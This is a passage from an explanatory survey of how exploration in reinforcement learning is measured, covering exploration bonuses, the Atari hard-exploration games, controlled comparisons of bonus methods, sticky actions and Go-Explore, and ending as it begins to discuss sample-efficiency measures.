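# Measuring exploration in reinforcement learning: hard-exploration benchmarks and criteria beyond cumulative reward

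## Exploration in reinforcement learning and how it came to be judged by game scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to act in its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The reward doesn't indicate which action would have been right, so the agent has to gather evidence by trying different ones. *Exploration* means choosing actions for what they reveal about the environment, and not only for the reward the agent expects from them.

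For years researchers judged exploration mainly by the score an agent reached in a few Atari games where points are rare. The reason this seemed reasonable is easier to see in a problem much smaller than a video game.

### A robot on a grid

As an example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and can move one square up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The top-right corner gives a reward of 1, and every other square gives 0. The state is the square the robot is on. One attempt is an *episode*, which ends when the robot reaches the top-right corner or after eight steps, the fewest needed to get there. The *horizon*, the number of steps in an episode, is therefore eight. ("Horizon" can also mean the number of steps over which an action's consequences matter.) The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, here either 0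 or 1.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *value function* puts a number on how good a policy is from a given state onward. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition, the expected return with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot's policy heads straight for the far corner, the starting square has a value of 0.9⁷, about 0.48. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate action values can act well by taking the highest-valued action in each state. But an agent has to estimate these values from experience, which a new agent doesn't have.

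Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, 70 end in the corner, so a robot moving at random reaches it about once in 936 episodes. On a ten-by-ten grid, where the shortest route takes eighteen steps, it would succeed about once in 1.4 million. When rewards are *sparse*, the time random exploration needs can grow rapidly with the distance to the reward. Salimans and Chen (2018) make the same point in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* with a cliff walk in which one of two actions leads forward and the other over the edge. With N states in a row, random action needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward at the end.

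Rewards can also be *deceptive*, drawing the agent away from something better. *First return, then explore* (2020) treats sparse and deceptive rewards together as the common situation in which reinforcement learning struggles. Suppose the square just to the right of the robot's start gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. The robot will find it by chance almost at once. It must then choose between *exploiting* what it knows, for a sure 0.1 each time, and *exploring*, which usually yields less but might find the reward of 1. With the small reward in the way, a random search needs about 1,870 episodes on average to reach the far corner, so exploring this way is worthwhile for a robot with ten thousand episodes left but not for one with fifty. A methodical robot that headed in each episode for a square it had not yet visited would reach the corner within 24 episodes, and exploration methods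 try to get as close to that as they can.

The simplest method in wide use is *epsilon-greedy* action:

- with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest estimated value Q(s, a);
- with probability ε, take an action at random.

With ε at 0.1 and four actions, an epsilon-greedy robot takes any particular action other than its current favourite with probability 0.025. Once the robot has learned about the small prize, its estimates in the nearby squares all favour moving back toward the prize, so the chance of it taking a given sequence of three steps away is about 1 in 64,000. Epsilon-greedy exploration mostly stays close to the best known behaviour, which is fine if something better lies a step or two away.

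### Paying the agent for novelty

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it reaches states it finds new or hard to predict. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), a controlled comparison of such bonuses, writes the general form as

total reward = environment reward + β × bonus

where β is a positive number that sets how much novelty counts. The learning algorithm itself need not change. It maximises the new total, and because value estimates carry the bonus backward along the path, the agent can learn to travel some distance to a place that is worth seeing.

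On the grid, the obvious bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to square s. This bonus fails in a video game because almost no screen recurs exactly, so nearly every count stays at zero and nearly every state looks equally new.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They start from a density model, which assigns a probability to a screen given the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has observed it once more. If the model were a plain tally of N sightings in n steps, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

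pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large. By design, a new screen that resembles earlier ones also gets a pseudo-count above zero. In the main experiments, the bonus was β/√(pseudo-count + 0.01) with β at 0.05, so an entirely new screen gets 0.5 and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 gets 0.005. Pseudo-counts match real counts only loosely. In a test on the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, they rose roughly in line with real visits but were only a fraction of them.

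Prediction error offers another route to novelty: if the agent cannot predict what happens next, it has probably not been there often. Predicting raw pixels is a poor way to do this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which stay unpredictable forever and do not matter to the agent. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works in three steps:

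1. An encoder turns each screen into a list of features. Training pushes these features to support an *inverse model*, which guesses from two successive screens which action the agent took between them. Features that have nothing to do with the agent's actions do not help with that guess, so the encoder has no incentive to keep them.
2. A *forward model* predicts the next screen's features from the current features and the action.
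3. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of the forward model's prediction.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested its curiosity bonus in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom. The only reward was +1 for finding a vest, which was about 350 steps from the farthest room by the shortest route. The agent needed far less interaction with the maze to reach the vest with the bonus than without it.

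Random network distillation (RND), described by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, predicts the output of a frozen neural network with random weights instead of predicting the future. A second network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that output, and its squared error is the bonus. Burda and colleagues reason that prediction error has several causes: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Randomness causes the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which an agent that earns reward for failed predictions settles in front of a screen of static. RND removes randomness and missing capacity as sources of error because the frozen network's output is a fixed function of the observation,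 which the second network can in principle match. The bonus is still hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that it is a distance with no fixed scale, and that how fast it fades with repeated visits depends on the details of training.

All of these bonuses require the experimenter to choose β. Sasikumar found that 0.05 worked best in four of the five games tested, but in Freeway it left the chicken standing at the roadside, collecting novelty bonuses from the changing traffic. Lowering β to 0.035 got the chicken across the road.

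### Atari games become the test

Comparing methods like these requires common tasks. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) provided them by wrapping an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, in a standard interface. The agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score, and an episode ends when the game does. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting, and designed by someone other than the experimenter, and they warned against judging general ability on a handful of benchmark problems. They tuned their own agents on five games, tested them on fifty others, and reported average scores. They singled out Montezuma's Revenge as needing planning far beyond their methods.

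The environment became the standard test after Mnih and colleagues published the deep Q-network (DQN) in 2013. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes DQN's main advance as learning joystick actions directly from raw pixels. DQN estimates action values with a neural network and explores with epsilon-greedy action selection. This exploration method was enough for many games, and the games where it wasn't became a research topic.

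The list of exceptions that stuck comes from an appendix to the pseudo-count paper. There Bellemare and colleagues offered what they called a rough taxonomy. A game was easy if local exploration such as epsilon-greedy could reach a high-scoring policy, and hard if it could not. They divided the hard games into ten with frequent rewards and seven with sparse ones:

- Freeway
- Gravitar
- Montezuma's Revenge
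- Pitfall!
- Private Eye
- Solaris
- Venture

Later papers treated the seven as the standard hard-exploration games, and Burda and colleagues repeat the list, adding that algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in them. This overstates the difficulty of Freeway, where plain DQN scores about 30 in the pseudo-count paper's results, though A3C, another standard learning algorithm, scores 0. Whether a game is hard therefore depends partly on which agent is playing it. The taxonomy is still in use. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) takes its ten test games from the group with frequent rewards, although it lists BattleZone in place of Bank Heist.

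Montezuma's Revenge became the emblem of the seven. The player moves through rooms full of traps, 24 to a level, and the first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the player must

1. climb down a ladder,
2. jump to a rope and from there to a raised platform,
3. climb down a second ladder,
4. walk left and jump over a rolling skull,
5. climb a third ladder to the key.

The agent dies if it touches the skull or walks off a platform on the way to the key, and it scores no points until it gets there. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each stage, which makes it far smaller than any one of them. They put random play at one reward in about half a million steps. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) attributes the difficulty in particular to epsilon-greedy action, which cannot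 hold a consistent course for long enough.

DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C also scored a steady 0 after more than 200 million frames, and that the trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' DQN agent had reached two rooms without the pseudo-count bonus and fifteen with it, and one run later scored 6,600 points consistently. Two years later, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, in experiments that mostly ran for about two billion frames. Because the baseline was zero and progress could be counted in rooms, the game made it easy to show that an exploration method worked, and its score became the standard result to report.

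*First return, then explore* reported in 2020 that its algorithm, Go-Explore, had solved every remaining unsolved Atari game, meaning every game in which no algorithm had yet beaten humans under the usual evaluation rules. Researchers still compete on these games under tighter restrictions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent that learns from a single stream of experience, without many copies of the game running in parallel. It performs best among such agents on a set of ten difficult games, with its largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

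### Finding, learning and repeating

To score well at the end of training, an agent has to find reward, learn from what it found, and repeat the behaviour reliably. An agent can do some of these without the others, and the Atari papers contain good examples of each case.

Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the RND bonus alone, without using the game's score as a reward. In the best setting, one run explored 21 rooms, and in four runs out of five the best return was 6,700 points, slightly above the 2016 record. Returns were not consistently high, because the bonus gave the agent no incentive to repeat an interaction once it had become familiar. Average score therefore understates how well these agents explored. Agents can also score points in ways the game's designers never intended. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in Montezuma's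 Revenge. In one particular room, a player who jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects a reward.

Learning can fail even when exploration succeeds. Bellemare and colleagues modified DQN to base its value estimates partly on the return the agent later collected. Without this change, an agent with the exploration bonus still explored significantly more than one with no bonus, but its network could not maintain good value estimates and its performance soon collapsed. The choice of learner also mattered. Their modified DQN averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, while A3C with a bonus of the same form averaged 1,127 after 200 million. A3C's average fell to 142.5 when losing a life also counted as the end of an episode.

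Game scores can also reward repetition. The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic, meaning the same moves always led to the same result, and *Dopamine* (2018) points out that this rewarded agents that could memorise a sequence of actions. As a remedy, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed *sticky actions*, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 25 per cent. Salimans and Chen recorded one human demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, started their agent near the end of it, and moved the starting point back toward the beginning as the agent improved, so the human player had already done most of the exploration. The trained agent scored 74,500, more than any previously published result, but averaged only about 10,000 with sticky actions.

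*Go-Explore* (2019) separates exploration from policy training. Its first phase keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how to get back to them, returns to one of them, and explores from there. A second phase then trains a policy that can follow the solution found when the environment is random. Before there is any policy to score, the first phase has therefore already produced a record of what the search reached.

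## Why high scores in Montezuma's Revenge say little about exploration

An agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge depends on how it explores, how well it learns from what it finds, how long it trains and how much the test setup helps it. Published agents usually differ in several of these. The pseudo-count agent of 2016 trained for 100 million frames and the RND agent of 2018 for 1.97 billion, with different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from the gap between their scores which exploration bonus led to better exploration.

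The 2019 workshop paper *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* varied only the exploration method and held the other factors fixed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. The scores below come from this full version, which first appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020.

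### One learner, six exploration methods

Every agent in the comparison used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, a successor to DQN. The version that Ali Taïga and colleagues chose adds three things to DQN:

- it updates its value estimates from three successive rewards at a time instead of one;
- it replays some stored experiences more often than others, favouring those that its estimates got most wrong;
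- it predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of just their average.

They kept Rainbow's original settings to avoid favouring any one bonus. Each agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and each score is averaged over five random seeds. The exploration methods were epsilon-greedy, RND, ICM, pseudo-counts with either a CTS or a PixelCNN density model, and NoisyNets, which uses no bonus but adds random noise to the agent's network weights. The agents with a bonus also took epsilon-greedy actions, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames.

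A bonus has its own settings, the most important of which is its weight β. Researchers usually tuned these settings on Montezuma's Revenge and then reported results on the other hard games, as did Ali Taïga and colleagues. For the CTS pseudo-count, they tried eight values of β between 0.0001 and 0.5 and kept the one with the best final score. They then ran the agents with the same settings on all the other games. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames for the seven hard games with sparse rewards, followed by four easy ones.

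| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
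| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 6,416 | 5,434 | 4,604 | 6,499 | 6,016 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

The bonuses clearly help on Montezuma's Revenge, where RND scored more than six times as much as epsilon-greedy. But when both bonuses ran on the same learner for the same time, RND barely beat the CTS pseudo-count, which is two years older, so most of the apparent progress between the two original papers disappears.

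The bonuses also had little or no advantage over epsilon-greedy on the other six hard games. The best bonus beat epsilon-greedy by a tenth of a point in Freeway, three and a half points in Pitfall! and about 1 per cent in Private Eye. No bonus beat it in Solaris or Venture. In Gravitar, epsilon-greedy scored 39 per cent more than the best bonus, and RND, which scored highest on Montezuma's Revenge, came last.

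Two of these games could hardly have separated the methods. In Freeway, every method scored close to the maximum of 34. Pitfall! has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and deducts points for many ordinary mishaps. According to *Go-Explore*, learning agents in Pitfall! end up standing still or pacing back and forth near the start, which loses them no points. An agent can therefore score just below zero while hardly exploring at all, and one that explored more could easily score lower.

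In Private Eye, the ranking of methods can depend heavily on when training stops. After 50 million frames, ICM had 12,156 points and epsilon-greedy had 128. After 100 million, PixelCNN led with 26,765. After 200 million, PixelCNN had dropped to 12,211 and epsilon-greedy had caught up with ICM. Some of these changes are probably luck, because each method had five runs and the rewards come in large lumps.

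### Easier games and the choice of settings

A good exploration method should help where exploration is hard and cost little where it is easy. The bonuses didn't manage the second part reliably. In the four easy games of the table, the CTS pseudo-count lost to epsilon-greedy in three and won by a wide margin in Seaquest. Some of the losses elsewhere were drastic:

- in Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 against epsilon-greedy's 12,578;
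- in Enduro, ICM scored 32 against 2,153;
- in Elevator Action, CTS scored 0 against 75,946.

Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that performance on Montezuma's Revenge was anticorrelated with performance across the whole collection. A bonus changes what the agent maximises, which can draw it away from points it would otherwise have found, as with the Freeway chicken that stood at the roadside collecting novelty bonuses. NoisyNets, which doesn't change the reward, was the only method that clearly improved on epsilon-greedy across the collection. It did worse than every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so a researcher who judged by that game alone would have rejected it.

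Settings chosen for Montezuma's Revenge could make an agent explore too much in easy games, so Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned CTS and RND again on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores on those five games rose. In Seaquest, for example, the CTS agent's advantage over epsilon-greedy went from 120 to 140 per cent. Neither method improved on easy games outside the tuning set. For RND, the new search selected the same β as the old one, 0.00005, so tuning β on Montezuma's Revenge can't explain RND's poor results elsewhere.

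Tuning on the test game still distorts the comparison between games, because the Montezuma's Revenge score is the best of several attempts at that game, while the Gravitar score comes from settings that nobody adjusted for Gravitar. The Arcade Learning Environment's designers intended researchers to tune on a few games and then test on many others. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* repeated that advice in 2018 and noted that researchers followed it inconsistently, with some tuning on the whole collection or separately for each game.

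Longer training did little to help the bonuses in the hard games either. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores in these games mostly levelled off and sometimes fell, while scores in the easy games kept rising. The exception was RND, which kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that the bonus may eventually shrink to almost nothing, by which time ε is also too low for random actions to find much. They also concede that settings tuned for a billion frames would probably have done better.

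### How much of the score belongs to the learner

Ali Taïga and colleagues report that each bonus, after 200 million frames with Rainbow, scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge than in the paper that introduced it. The CTS pseudo-count, for example, averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames with the modified DQN of 2016, and 5,119 with Rainbow. The two set-ups also differed in other details, but the idea behind the bonus was the same. Someone who saw only the two scores might have attributed the difference to a new exploration method.

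The sparse-reward games were also labeled hard based on the performance of one learner, DQN, and the label does not always fit when the learner is stronger. Rainbow with epsilon-greedy averaged 1,592 in Venture, for which *First return, then explore* lists an average human score of 1,187. The workshop paper suggests that progress on these games may have come from better *credit assignment* (working out which earlier actions led to a reward).

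Rainbow may also provide some of the benefit that a bonus gave weaker learners. Suppose an agent finds a key by chance once in ten thousand episodes. An ordinary learner rarely sees that event in its stored experience and so learns little from it, and a bonus helps by sending the agent back to the same place. Rainbow can replay the one success many times. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the missing gains, but they did not test it.

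*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* acknowledges the most serious objection to its comparison, which is that its RND agent used only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to the original paper's final score. For instance, Burda and colleagues' agent learned the value of future bonuses separately from the value of future points, which let it combine the two more flexibly. The workshop paper says that such techniques would probably help the other bonuses too, but leaves testing this to future work.

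I think the objection is right about RND and limits what the comparison can establish. The comparison shows that adding the bonus alone to a strong learner gave a large gain on the game used for tuning and almost none on the other hard games. It does not show that the complete RND system is no better than epsilon-greedy on Gravitar or Solaris. Better systems for those games existed. *First return, then explore* gives the best earlier Gravitar score as 3,906, about twice what epsilon-greedy reached with Rainbow.

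The same objection makes the original Montezuma's Revenge scores harder to interpret as evidence about exploration. If techniques other than the exploration bonus were critical to RND's score, the score reflects the combination of techniques rather than the bonus alone. The Gravitar results also don't prove that epsilon-greedy explored Gravitar better, because all the results are scores, and an agent with a bonus may have seen more of the game but earned fewer points.

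### Memorised moves and the case for sticky actions

A controlled comparison can separate the effect of the exploration bonus from that of the learning algorithm, but a test can also make exploration easier than it looks. The agent may be able to memorise moves in a game that always plays out the same way, return to saved positions, or use a description of the game supplied by a person. Burda and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018, writing that methods with human demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state had made significant progress on Montezuma's Revenge, while the best methods without such aids had found about half the rooms.

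The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic because the Atari 2600 itself had no source of randomness. To show what an agent could get away with, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm its authors named the Brute:

1. The Brute records every history of moves and screens it has been through as a branch of a tree.
2. It works backward from the ends of the branches to find the return that each choice led to. Because nothing is random, one try per choice gives an exact answer.
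3. It follows the best branch so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

The Brute never learns that similar screens call for similar moves, yet in an earlier test it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Determinism helps it explore as well as score, because replaying the same moves always takes it back to the furthest point it has reached.

Sticky actions make memorised sequences unreliable. At each frame, the game usually has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A new action therefore takes effect immediately 75 per cent of the time, and the chance of a delay of three frames or more is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. An agent that reacts to the screen can adjust to these delays, but a memorised sequence is reproduced exactly only if every change of action happens on time. For a sequence with 20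 changes, that happens about once in 315 attempts.

The experiment with the Brute supports this. After 50 million frames of Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points without sticky actions and 308 with them, while DQN averaged 3,501 and 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, and DQN's barely changed. Sticky actions thus penalised memorisation but left the games roughly as difficult as before for an agent that looks at the screen, which was one of the design aims.

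*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares several other ways of adding randomness. The most common was to begin each episode with a random number of *no-ops*, frames in which the agent does nothing. This shifts the game's timing at the start, but everything afterward remains deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect at all. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones prevents memorisation, but a single random move can be fatal in a game like Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge. With sticky actions, a player near the edge can stop pressing the joystick one step early, which leaves only a small chance that the last move carries it over.

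The difference between no-ops and sticky actions matters enough that *First return, then explore* excludes results obtained only with no-ops from its list of the best earlier scores. But sticky actions affect only the timing of moves. The layout of rooms, traps and keys in Montezuma's Revenge is the same in every episode, so an agent may memorize that one map.

### Go-Explore: saved states and knowledge of the game

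Go-Explore, which has some of the highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge, used saved positions and, in its best versions, knowledge of the game. Its developers designed it to fix two failures of bonus-driven agents. The first is *detachment*. For example, an agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the western one and then wander into the eastern one. When it has finished there, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the western maze, and it has already used up the bonuses along the way, so it has no incentive to return. The second is *derailment*, in which an agent that keeps taking exploratory actions while trying to return to a distant place often makes a fatal mistake on the way.

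The version in *Go-Explore* explores as follows:

1. **Sort the screens into cells.** A cell is a group of similar game states. In the version without knowledge of the game, the program turns the screen into a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few levels of brightness, and screens that then look identical share a cell.
2. **Choose a cell from the archive.** The archive starts with the opening position only. Cells that the agent has rarely visited, or that recently led to a new cell, have a better chance of selection.
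3. **Go back to it.** The program loads a saved copy of the emulator's state, so the agent is there at once and cannot fail on the way.
4. **Explore from it.** The agent acts at random for up to 100 steps, repeating its previous action 95 per cent of the time. No neural network takes part.
5. **Update the archive.** Each new cell goes in with the saved state, the score and the moves that led to it. If the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score, or in fewer moves with the same score, the new route replaces the old one.

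The search yields a list of moves that works only if nothing is random. In a second phase, a neural network learns to play the game from the screen with sticky actions and random no-ops switched on. Salimans and Chen used the same method with a human demonstration, but here the routes come from the search.

Loading saved states makes the problem much easier. Suppose the way to the first key has five stages, and random play gets through each one time in ten. From the start of the game, random play gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts. A program that can save after each stage needs about ten attempts per stage, or 50 altogether. It no longer has to get through every stage in a single attempt, and the need for a long chain of correct moves is what had made Montezuma's Revenge a hard-exploration game.

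Without knowledge of the game, the search visited 35 rooms on average in 1.2 billion frames and finished the first level in 57 runs out of 100. The trained networks then averaged 43,763 points, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier methods with exploration bonuses. The search also found a bug: a particular sequence of moves lets the player stay forever in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The highest-scoring route used this bug in 51 of the 57 successful runs, and the search's developers removed such routes before training. Otherwise, the score would have risen without the agent seeing anything new.

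In a second version, the developers defined the cells by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand. They wrote small programs to read these facts from the screen. The agent's exploratory moves were as random as before, but the search now found 238 rooms. The network trained in the second phase still saw only the screen, and its average score was 666,474.

That fifteenfold rise in score overstates the gain in exploration, because every level after the third is nearly identical to the third. The search supplied routes up to the end of level 3, and the trained networks then finished about 50 levels on average, mostly by repeating what they had already learned. The best run reached 18 million points over 1,441 levels.

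In Pitfall!, the version of Go-Explore without knowledge of the game found 22 rooms, which its developers believed was more than any earlier method had found. It collected no rewards, so its score was no better than that of an agent that stands still. Many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so the shrunken images grouped together places that required different moves. Once the cells included the room number, the search found all 255 rooms, and the trained networks averaged 59,494 points.

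The blog post that first announced these results started a debate about whether researchers should allow resets to saved states. Most of the compared methods had dealt with randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore dealt with it only in the second phase. The developers had also tested the final agents with no-ops alone for the blog post, and they added sticky actions for the later paper.

*Go-Explore* defends its approach by distinguishing two kinds of problem. For a robot that trains in a simulator, only the reliability of the final behaviour matters, so engineers may as well use the simulator's ability to save and load. An agent that learns directly in the world can't do this. The paper proposes separate benchmarks for the two cases and limits its claims to the first. It also describes how deterministic training could go wrong. If the shortest route crosses a busy highway, a search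 without randomness will eventually find a sequence of steps that happens to miss every car, and will prefer it to a longer route over a bridge. No network can then learn to repeat the crossing safely.

I find this defence reasonable for robotics, but it implies that scores obtained with resets can't be compared directly with scores obtained without them.

*First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021, also describes a version without resets. Instead of loading a saved state, the agent uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, a network that receives the target cell as an input along with the screen and learns to travel there. Because distant targets are hard to reach, the program gives the network intermediate goals along the best known route. On arrival, the agent either acts at random or follows its policy, with equal probability. The game is random throughout training, so no second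 phase is necessary. The agent eventually discovered over four times as many new cells by following its policy as by acting at random.

The table compares the average scores of the versions in the two papers.

| Version | What defines a cell | How the agent returns | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | shrunken screen | saved state | 43,763 | no reward found |
| 2019 | facts about the game | saved state | 666,474 | 59,494 |
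| 2021 | shrunken screen, with automatic adjustment | saved state | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | facts about the game | saved state | over 1.7 million | 102,571 |
| 2021 | facts about the game | learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The results in the last row address the criticism about resets and determinism. Scores fell sharply without saved states but remained far above earlier results and were still rising when training stopped. Knowledge of the game doesn't fully explain the high scores either. *First return, then explore* cites a count-based bonus method that used the same facts about Montezuma's Revenge and scored 12,240, about an eighth as much. Remembering places and returning to them before exploring seems to be a real advance.

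The criticism about built-in knowledge still applies. Every main result relied on human-defined cells, saved states, or both. The learned policy used the cells, and the version without them used saved states. The experiments with saved states also used 30 billion frames, 150 times as many as the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues.

The *Nature* paper also gives separate scores for the routes the search found and for the network trained on them. In Gravitar, the search found routes worth 13,385 points, and the trained network averaged 7,588. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search scored 24,758 and the network scored 43,791 because it improved on the routes it learned from. The network's score alone would understate the exploration in Gravitar and overstate it in Montezuma's Revenge.

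### The same games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite scores in these games as evidence of exploration. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) propose a bonus for improvements in the agent's predictions, mainly to resist distraction by noise. They report that an agent with this bonus earned points in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. They also plot how many states the agent visited, which supports the claim about exploration more directly than the points do. Their wider Atari test is less convincing because the six games they describe as hard-exploration include Space Invaders and Up'n Down, which the 2016 taxonomy classes as easy. A higher score in either game may well come from better learning rather than better exploration.

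Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, address a flaw in RND. The trained network sometimes predicts the frozen network's output correctly even for unfamiliar inputs, so the bonus disappears where it should be high. They test the bonus directly on a toy problem in which the data form a ring, and show that the empty middle gets a low bonus although no data lie there. They also ran experiments on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge, Frogger, Freeway and Venture, where the gains were most visible on Montezuma's Revenge. Given the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, one would expect this pattern from almost any bonus, and Freeway has little room left for improvement.

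Some tests still rely on knowledge of the game. *TopoExplore* (2026) presents a search method that, like Go-Explore, keeps an archive of cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, the method reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the console's memory and recognises doors by a colour that the researchers set by hand. It also uses Go-Explore's preference for higher levels and for cells with more keys. The comparison with Go-Explore is fair because both methods ran with the same Atari settings, and the researchers fixed their method's own settings on separate mazes before any Atari run. But the absolute scores still reflect what people know about the game.

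*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* tests its tree search on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture with sticky actions, and on two robot-control tasks. The search treats losing a life as a dead end, although *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* had recommended ending episodes only when the game ends, to avoid using game-specific information. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added another dead end by hand to stop the search from exploiting the bug with the key and the skull. This rule makes the score more meaningful, but adding it required someone to watch how the agent was earning its points.

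Some researchers have changed how they use Atari. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* runs its ten hard games alongside Craftax, an open-ended game that tests exploration over long horizons. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) cite the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues as their reason for mixing hard and easy games. Their method raises the estimated value of actions the agent has never tried, whereas an ordinary bonus takes effect only after the first visit. They tested this idea on small problems where they could measure how many states the agent covered, and used Atari mainly to show that the method scales to larger problems. They admit that the reasons for the Atari scores are hard to discern.

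## Measuring how much experience an agent needs

*Sample efficiency* is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given standard. A score at the end of training doesn't show this. Researchers measure sample efficiency in several ways, which can rank the same two agents differently.

### Two agents and four measures

Most of these measures start from a *learning curve*, a plot of the agent's score against its experience so far. The unit of experience matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that spends 9,999 steps mapping a maze in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100 steps. If we count episodes, the first agent seems to learn faster because it does so well in its second episode, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. In many Atari games, episodes last longer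 for better players, so *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends counting frames, including those the agent skips. Atari agents usually choose an action only once every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million agent steps.

As an example, agent A scores 0 for its first 1 million steps and 0.8 from then on. Agent B scores 0 for 4 million steps and then 1, the highest possible score. Each episode lasts 100 steps. Here are four ways to compare them:

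- **Final return at a fixed budget** is the score when training stops. B wins at any budget above 4 million steps.
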